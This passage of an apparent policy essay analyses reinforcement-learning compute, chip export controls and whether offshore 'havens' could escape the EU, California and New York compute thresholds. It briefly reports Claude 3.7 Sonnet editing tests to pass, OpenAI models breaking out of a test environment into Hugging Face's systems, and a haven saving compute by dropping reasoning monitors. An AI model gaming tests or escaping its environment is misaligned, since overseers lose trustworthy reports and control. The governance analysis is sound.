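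He supports the point with a SemiAnalysis estimate of how Anthropic and OpenAI together use their compute. In the estimate, pretraining's share falls from 67% in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while the share of post-training, including RL, rises from 5% to 55%. The figures for the most recent quarters are projections, and they cover whole research programmes rather than single models. But if they are roughly right, a laboratory with 1 GW of capacity would devote about 550 MW to post-training, about 60 times the 9 MW that Cursor's run would need.

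This makes skipping pretraining much less attractive. If the same shares applied to a single model, a developer that imported the base model would save only 11% of the training compute (7 ÷ 62). Importing a model such as Kimi K3, which has already had extensive RL, would save more, but the developer would still have to match any further RL its rivals had done.

RL also needs more hardware than pretraining for the same number of operations. At the midpoints of Epoch AI's efficiency ranges, performing 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 21,000 GB200 chips for pretraining and about 41,000 for RL. Patel and AJ wrote in June 2025 that RL was still using only tens of thousands of chips. A haven would have needed a site of that size to match the leaders then, and would probably need a much larger one now.

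Part of the growth comes from longer tasks. Lambert cites data from Microsoft AI on a million rollouts from one day of training. The median rollout lasted 7 minutes in mathematics and science but 93 minutes in software engineering, where the model took 249 turns. More chips can produce more of these rollouts at once but can't make each one much faster. If every training step had to wait for a 93-minute rollout, a run with as many steps as R1-Zero's (10,400) would last almost two years. Running generation and training in parallel avoids much of this delay.

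Long rollouts also take up more memory, and grader models and monitoring add compute. OpenAI has said that monitoring its models' reasoning added about 20% to the compute of the activity it monitored. A developer in a haven with no monitoring rules could save that compute, but it would be less likely to notice a break-in like the one in July 2026, when OpenAI models in a test environment broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face.

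### Chip export controls

A haven needs chips as well as a building, and US export controls cover nearly all the best ones. The current rules took effect on 19 November 2026 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). They apply based on both where the chips go and who uses them.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a high risk that chips will be passed on to others. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the rule also restores licence requirements for three groups of countries, known as D:1, D:4 and D:5. Saudi Arabia and the UAE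 were in group D:4 when the United States extended its chip controls to that group in 2023.

Argentina was in none of the three groups then and is not one of the five newly listed countries. So a developer there could probably import chips without a licence, unless it belonged to a company from a restricted country. But the Commerce Department can add countries to the list, and it threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter chip controls.

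The rule also restricts renting chips. A data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses controlled chips to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. A GB200 has about 40,000 units, so the limit is about 300 chips, less than a tenth of what the Composer 2 run would need.

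Data centres that work as a single system count together, so a Chinese company can't avoid the limit by renting a few hundred chips at each of several linked sites. Data centres that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, and the bureau will decide each application individually. A haven could still host large RL runs by its own companies, but Chinese companies would need American permission to use American chips there.

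Even a friendly government may have to accept conditions to get American chips. The Straits Times reports that the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. Such conditions could conflict with building on a Chinese model, though they evidently didn't rule it out entirely at first. G42 helped to build K2 Think from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, and the model came out later in the same year that the two governments announced the campus.

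The November rule also formally repealed the January 2025 framework, which the government had never enforced. The repeal removed the export classification for model weights, so for now the ordinary US rules restrict a haven's access to chips far more than its access to models, although the June 2026 directive to Anthropic showed how quickly that could change.

### Which chips can be scattered or old?

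The environments are the easiest part to distribute because they run on ordinary processors. For Composer 2, Cursor used several types of processor across four regions and AI chips in three, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*. Training continued even when some of the services that supplied rollouts and environments failed completely. A country with an unreliable grid, or one at risk of attack, could therefore host these services more safely than the training cluster.

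The chips that update the weights need fast connections to one another, and they are harder to replace with other types. Cursor wrote its own low-level software for the most demanding calculations, and it works only on Nvidia's Blackwell chips. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reports that Humain runs chips from Nvidia's rival AMD in Saudi Arabia. A developer would have to rewrite software like Cursor's before using it on those chips.

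Generators can be far from the trainer, but not every chip is suitable, because they must calculate nearly the same probabilities as the trainer or training becomes unstable. Cursor used a 4-bit number format that Nvidia's earlier chips don't support in hardware. When it tried a faster, slightly less exact method of division in this format, training failed after about a hundred steps. Older chips would need another format, and the developer would have to check that their results still matched the trainer's.

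Memory is another obstacle. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so one copy needs at least 20 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each, but only nine GB200s. Older chips are more useful for work outside the main loop, such as running smaller graders, filtering tasks or generating synthetic data.

### Renting RL abroad

A developer can also rent the chips that generate rollouts, as Cursor did through Fireworks AI. Moonshot calls the Fireworks service a "hosted RL and inference platform" in a post that Willison reproduces. If a haven's developer rented four-fifths of its chips, the Composer 2 run would need only about 900 chips and 2 MW in the haven.

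The developer could also rent the training. Applied Compute offers full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 as a service. Patel and AJ describe how OpenAI has offered RL on its own models, with the customer supplying the tasks and the grader. A developer using such a service would need no AI chips at home. But the provider or its government could end the service, and most of the computing would take place under another country's laws.

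### Tasks and graders

Cursor never trained Composer 2 on the same task twice, so the run must have needed a great many tasks. It can't have used more than about 70 trillion rollout tokens. At a million tokens per rollout and 16 rollouts per task, both hypothetical figures, that limit allows about 4.4 million tasks. Writing that many at a hypothetical $100 each would cost $440 million, about 15 times as much as renting the chips. The true number of tasks may have been much lower, but few developers could pay people to write them all.

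Software can make many of the tasks, as Cursor's did for Composer 2.5. A developer can also reuse tasks, since Tan and colleagues found no significant harm from up to 25 repetitions. In the example, 25 repetitions would reduce the number of tasks to 175,000 and their cost to $17.5 million. When Cognition tripled its environments for SWE-2, it also added instructions for the model to follow.

Tasks outside coding and mathematics often need experts to write them. Patel and AJ report that laboratories hire people with science doctorates to write difficult questions and grading criteria, often through companies such as Scale AI and Mercor. OpenAI recruited more than 260 doctors to write criteria for a health benchmark. Patel and AJ expected laboratories to eventually do RL in hundreds of specialised fields. Few buyers publish what they pay, but The Information reported in September 2025 that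 Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments over the following year. A haven that wanted a model with frontier-level breadth might have to spend on a similar scale.

A small set of well-chosen tasks can improve a model a lot. Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions with answers for one stage of RL on its Qwen3 model. Each question had to be new to the model and difficult but solvable, and together they had to cover many subjects. Finding such questions takes a lot of compute, because the developer has to run the model on many candidates. Alibaba then ran another stage of RL in more than 20 fields, but did not say how many tasks it used.

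The checks must also resist gaming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited a program's tests to make them pass instead of fixing the program. Anthropic greatly reduced this behaviour in Claude 4 by improving its environments, making the rewards clearer and monitoring the model. A newcomer could use its imported model to look for weak checks, as Cognition did with early versions of SWE-2.

Even with good tasks, the software that runs them is hard to build. An environment has to respond quickly, survive crashes and keep the model from affecting anything outside it. Cursor passes all internet traffic from its environments through a filter. It also runs a separate copy of its product's servers so the model's tools behave as they would for a customer. Patel and AJ say RL takes a much larger engineering team than pretraining.

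### User data and researchers

Patel and AJ think the most valuable data is records of how people use a product. A company with such records can train a specialised model without spending as much on synthetic data. Cursor, for instance, could base its training tasks on its customers' requests. A new developer in a haven would have few customers to learn from. The haven's government could use the model in public offices and state companies, but that would produce good data only on the kinds of work they do.

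Researchers may be harder to replace than data. Khatri and colleagues, Cursor and others have published a good deal about their methods, but Lambert says the open literature on post-training still has large gaps, and that some of the missing ideas will matter for at least five years. A newcomer would have to rediscover what is missing through experiments or hire people who already know it.

A haven may have more people to hire than it used to. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's *AI Index*, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017, with an 80% drop in 2025 alone. But those who stay away won't necessarily go to a haven. Woodward and Rogoyski expect experts to move to the countries with the best pay and the most powerful infrastructure, which favours the Gulf states over Argentina.

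AI could also reduce the number of engineers a newcomer needs. Patel and AJ noted in 2025 that much of a laboratory's work is tedious engineering, such as getting more speed out of the chips, and that OpenAI's employees already used its coding agent to help build the next version. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, and a haven's developer could use an imported one for its engineering.

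### Serving the finished model

A developer that wants users, and the revenue and data they bring, also needs chips to run the model. A government that wanted a model as large as Kimi K3 only for its own analysts could manage with a single rack of 72 GB200s, but a public service needs more chips as it grows.

Generating a token takes about 2 operations per active parameter, or 2.1 × 10^11 for a model of K3's size. At 10% of its 16-bit peak, a GB200 would produce about 1,200 tokens a second. If a million people each used 50,000 tokens a day, they would use an average of 580,000 tokens a second. Serving them would take about 480 chips, or 1,400 if peak demand is three times the average. The 4,600 chips from the Composer 2 example could serve about 3 million such users, and 100 million users would need about 144,000 chips and 290 MW.

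A chip can't serve customers and train the next model at the same time. According to Patel and AJ, DeepSeek left more chips for research in 2025 by having each chip that served customers handle more requests at once. This slowed its answers to about 20 tokens a second, which was unpleasant for users.

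## How do laws decide whose training counts?

Composer 2 took roughly 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Moonshot performed about a quarter of that and Cursor the rest. A law that applies above a certain amount of compute needs a rule for adding up two companies' compute, and another for deciding which of them must comply. The EU and California count later RL as well as pretraining, but their thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and California's law is much less clear about training that another company did.

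### What the EU counts

The EU's AI Act sets duties at two levels, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how officials intend to apply them. A model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 FLOP to train and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model is among the most advanced and poses systemic risk. The provider must then also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. Providers can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk if its abilities or impact justify it.

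The guidelines aren't binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after these powers took effect.

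The 10^25 threshold dates from 2023. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would soon pass it, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments wanted one. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. The amendments that took effect in July mostly delayed other parts of the Act, and Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) lists no change to the threshold. Mayer Brown dates the guidelines to 2026, while the European Commission's *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) dates them to July 2025. A revised version may therefore exist, but both sources give the same 10^23 criterion.

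For the 10^25 FLOP threshold, the Commission wants providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities. A developer that starts from existing weights must add the compute that produced them. It must also count the compute used to generate private training data, including data it discards. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. The annex on counting doesn't mention RL rollouts, but a rollout is data that a model generates for its own training, so the same reasoning should cover discarded rollouts. In the earlier example run, discarded rollouts helped raise the count from 8 to 16 FLOP per active parameter per token. The Commission accepts estimates within 30%, so the choice of what to count matters more than the permitted error.

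Providers needn't count evaluations, exploratory experiments, the training of reward models, or the training of "parent" models that they distil into the final one toward the total. Excluding parent models could leave out a good deal of RL. DeepSeek distilled V4-Pro from specialist models, and V4-Pro's pretraining alone took about 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold. If the specialists' RL took another 10^24 FLOP, excluding it might keep V4-Pro under a threshold it would otherwise exceed.

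### When does a modifier become the provider?

A company that changes someone else's model doesn't automatically take on a provider's duties. The European Commission treats it as the provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, abilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, it compares the compute of the two stages:

modification compute > ⅓ × training compute of the original model

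The Commission chose a relative test because training on the same amount of new data takes more compute when the model is larger. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's compute, the cutoff is a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original has systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP if it doesn't. The Commission wrote in 2025 that few modifications might currently meet the test but that the number could grow.

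Cursor's training used about nine times the EU's one-third threshold, which is 2.0 × 10^24 FLOP based on Kimi K2.5's pretraining. Cursor is therefore the provider of Composer 2 in the EU, and because it started from Moonshot's weights, it has to count Moonshot's compute as well as its own. Even the lowest earlier estimate for the finished model, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's separate threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot keeps its ordinary duties for Kimi K2.5, which is below that second threshold unless Moonshot's own post-training used another 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

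The two tests can leave a model over the systemic-risk line with no provider responsible for it. A developer could add 3 × 10^24 FLOP of training to V4-Pro's base model, bringing the total to about 1.3 × 10^25. That is over the line, but the developer would have used slightly less than a third of the original's compute, so the one-third test would not make it the provider. DeepSeek wouldn't be responsible for the new version either, since the developer wasn't working on its behalf. The Commission could still step in, because the one-third test is only indicative.

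RL also counts for less in the one-third test than it does towards the 10^25 threshold. For models without systemic risk, the guidelines define training compute as the compute that directly contributes to weight updates. On a strict reading, that excludes generating rollouts, which is at least a quarter of the arithmetic in RL. The exclusion wouldn't bring Cursor under the limit, because its training is far above it, but it could matter for a smaller project.

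Under the guidelines, control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who has modified a model. If a company in a haven pays an American laboratory to run RL on a closed model and never receives the weights, the laboratory might remain the provider, and the extra training would then count as further development of the laboratory's own model.

The Act exempts open-weight models from some documentation duties, but only if they are released under a free and open-source licence and do not pose systemic risk. The Commission does not count a licence as free and open-source if it requires a separate agreement above a certain scale of use. Kimi K3's licence, with its $20 million revenue limit, would probably not qualify.

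### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, explicitly counts RL compute. It applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a law firm's summary, and FPF's *California’s SB 53*, from a think tank on privacy and technology, describe the count as cumulative.

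It is less clear whether the count is cumulative across companies. The law puts its duties on a "frontier developer", which it defines as a person who trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. Suppose one company pretrains a model with 6 × 10^25 operations and another adds 6 × 10^25 of RL. The total is 1.2 × 10^26, which makes the finished model a frontier model if the count includes both companies' work. But neither company has used 10^26 itself, so on a literal reading neither is a frontier developer and no one has to report on the model. A court could avoid this result by treating the first company's compute as part of what the second company used, since the law's formula includes the original run.

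A frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially changed frontier model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. "Large" frontier developers, whose annual revenue combined with that of their affiliates exceeds $500 million, must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally.

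By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in the state's law. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The first review is a chance to settle how the law should treat a developer that starts from a base model someone else trained.

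New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, as well as models distilled from them at a compute cost above $5 million, closing a gap that the EU's guidelines leave. While it was still a bill, FPF noted that its standard of liability was narrower than California's, because harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The original cost tests may therefore matter more as a model for other legislatures than as law in New York.

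### Proposals in Washington and a draft treaty

A federal bill could set a lower compute threshold than either state does. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) describes an Anthropic draft that classifies models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in October that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that some safety advocates thought the leaked draft would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and that Anthropic has promised to revise it.

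The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes much further. According to the magazine Reason, it would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. Because the ban on precursor systems depends on their traits, a developer couldn't avoid the ban by importing a base model.

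The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted an international agreement to do so. The draft, which Aaron Scher and colleagues published in 2025, would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It sets a separate, lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, so that a country could not accept the limit on pretraining and then improve existing models without restriction. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) describes the agreement's two main pillars as controls on chips and restrictions on research. The agreement restricts research because better algorithms and data would otherwise let developers make progress with the compute they still had.

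### Composer 2 under each text

The table uses the central estimates: 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP by Moonshot and 1.8 × 10^25 by Cursor.

| Text | Whose compute counts | Is Composer 2 over the line? | Who bears the duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | Moonshot's and Cursor's together | Yes: 2.4 × 10^25 against 10^25 | Cursor |
| California's SB 53 | Cursor's, and perhaps Moonshot's | No: at most 2.4 × 10^25 against 10^26 | Nobody |
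| New York's RAISE Act, June 2025 version | All operations used to train the model | No: 2.4 × 10^25 against 10^26 | Nobody |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | The result is the same with or without Moonshot's | Yes: at least 1.8 × 10^25 against 10^25 | Probably Cursor |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Post-training separately, and the whole run | Yes: 1.8 × 10^25 against 10^23 for post-training | The government where the training takes place |

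The results depend more on where a law sets its compute threshold than on whose compute it counts. They would be the same for Composer 2.5, at about 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP. Whose compute counts will matter more as developers build on larger base models from other companies. Repeating Cursor's Composer 2.5 training on Moonshot's Kimi K3 would take about 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which would cross California's threshold under any reading of the law. A developer that did half as much training would cross it only if Moonshot's compute also counted.

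### What does a haven change?

Cursor's duties under the EU's AI Act would be the same if it had trained Composer 2 in Argentina. The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is. The European Commission counts a model as placed on the market if customers reach it through a programming interface, download it from a public repository or use it inside an app. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market. A developer in a haven would therefore gain nothing from the haven's lighter rules on the part of its business that serves European customers.

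A developer can stay out of the EU market by clearly excluding the EU in its model's terms. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe, the second company becomes the model's provider. This rule prevents a simple form of evasion, in which a European firm buys a model from a regulatory haven and nobody is legally responsible for it.

Keeping a model in-house doesn't always put it outside the Act either. The guidelines count internal use if it is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies not to assume that an unreleased model is out of scope.

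The EU's power over a foreign developer comes mainly from its ability to restrict or recall a model in the European market. It would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets in Europe, and a recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. EU enforcement would also have little effect on a government that trained a model for its own army or analysts, or on a company that sold only to countries without such rules.

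SB 53 is less clear. Its definition of a frontier developer doesn't mention where the training happens, so as written it could cover a company in a haven. To enforce it, California would probably need the company to have some connection to the state, such as an office or customers there.

Rules that apply to training itself are easier to escape by moving abroad. MIRI's draft agreement would oblige each member government to stop large training runs in its jurisdiction, but a developer could still run them in a country that hadn't signed. The draft includes chip controls meant to keep such countries from getting enough hardware, much as export controls already try to do. Without the draft's controls, a limit on post-training would give developers a reason to relocate, and the model could be the easiest thing to take with them.

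### Are compute thresholds failing?

Toby Ord, the philosopher who questioned how well RL scales, argued more broadly against compute thresholds in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). A threshold on training compute is based on the assumption that a model's abilities are more or less settled when training ends. If developers get more of those abilities from inference compute, a model trained below the threshold may do what regulators expected only from models above it. For example, OpenAI's o1 became much more accurate with more inference compute, none of which would count under the training thresholds of the EU or California.

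More efficient training also weakens compute thresholds. Magic says its base model matches V4-Pro's, yet training it took only about a fiftieth of the compute at the EU's threshold. That threshold is also starting to catch models that are no longer near the frontier. Sacks puts the leading models at around 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed federal cutoff, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. Raising the threshold would exempt the weaker models but miss even more of the efficient ones, while lowering it would catch more of both.

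Defenders of thresholds can reply that much of the trouble comes from counting too little compute. If the EU had followed Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pretraining, Composer 2 would have counted as 0.6 × 10^25 FLOP and stayed below the threshold. Cumulative counting puts it well above. Cumulative counting also includes the inference used for rollouts during training, but not the inference that customers pay for later, so it addresses only the part of Ord's argument that concerns RL. It also requires knowing what training earlier developers did, which is possible for Kimi K2.5 but not for the leading closed models.

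Another answer is to regulate companies instead of individual models. California's $500 million revenue test partly does this, but it applies only to companies that train a frontier model. If a rule depended only on the company, regulators wouldn't need to decide where one model ends and the next begins, or whether distilled RL counts. But revenue is a poor test for a haven, where a state-funded laboratory could spend billions on training and sell nothing. A test based on spending, like the $100 million of compute in New York's original bill, would work better there.

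Rules could also refer directly to what a model can do. The AI Act already does so in part, since exceeding 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption about a model's abilities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), a report by Chinese and international experts, goes further and defines frontier AI by capability, with no fixed compute threshold. Its definition would include a strong model whether its abilities came from pretraining, RL or inference. Applying such a definition requires testing the model, however, and the report finds that most of the 24 countries it assessed are weaker in technical evaluation and verification than in setting up institutions. Test results can also go out of date quickly, as they did when Cognition's training greatly improved Kimi K3's cyber abilities.

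Because developers can estimate compute in advance, a compute threshold remains useful for deciding whom to examine early, provided officials can also regulate capable models that fall below it. The EU comes closest to this by combining a presumption based on compute with a power to designate models below the threshold, though designation helps only if the Commission learns about the model in time.

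### Telling RL from ordinary use

Current laws mostly rely on developers to report their own compute. An international limit on RL would need inspectors to check it, and RL is harder to recognise than pretraining. Most of the chips in an RL run generate text, just as chips serving customers do. MIRI's draft would let companies continue to serve existing models, so a data centre full of chips generating text would not in itself be a violation.

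No single difference between RL and ordinary use of a model is conclusive. Repeated attempts at the same tasks, automatic scoring and frequent weight updates all suggest RL, but an ordinary coding service may also try several solutions and test each one, and companies often update their products. A company could also save a model's answers and train on the best of them later, in another place, where the inspector would see only a modest amount of fine-tuning. Reading the chips' output would reveal more, but it would also expose customers' private data and companies' secrets.

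Scher lists 28 ways to verify restrictions on AI research, several of which could help here. Inspectors could use AI to review a company's code without showing the details to people. They could also test models regularly and ask for an explanation when abilities jump. Another option is to restrict chips to running approved models. This looks especially suitable for RL, which keeps changing the weights, so a chip that accepts only one approved set can't take part for long. It would also let customers keep their conversations private. But the restriction has to be impossible to bypass, and it works only on chips that inspectors know about. Scher cautions that some of the 28 mechanisms are not yet ready to use.

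A lower limit means inspectors have to find more chips. At the speed assumed earlier for a GB200, a post-training run of 10^23 FLOP would need only about 26 chips for 90 days, less than half of a single 72-chip rack. A run like Cursor's would need about 4,600 chips. Power use and chip sales could help reveal a run of that size, but would hardly help with the smaller one. The experiments behind better training methods can be even smaller. Scher cites an estimate that developers worked out around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, and considers clusters of that size effectively undetectable.

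Scher therefore suggests relying on people as well as machines to detect hidden projects. Governments could protect and pay whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does. It has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could work full-time at known developers' sites, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Both methods require some access to the people doing the work. A haven outside the agreement could refuse to admit inspectors. Other governments would then have to rely on intelligence gathering, offers of asylum to whistleblowers and what they could learn from chip sales.
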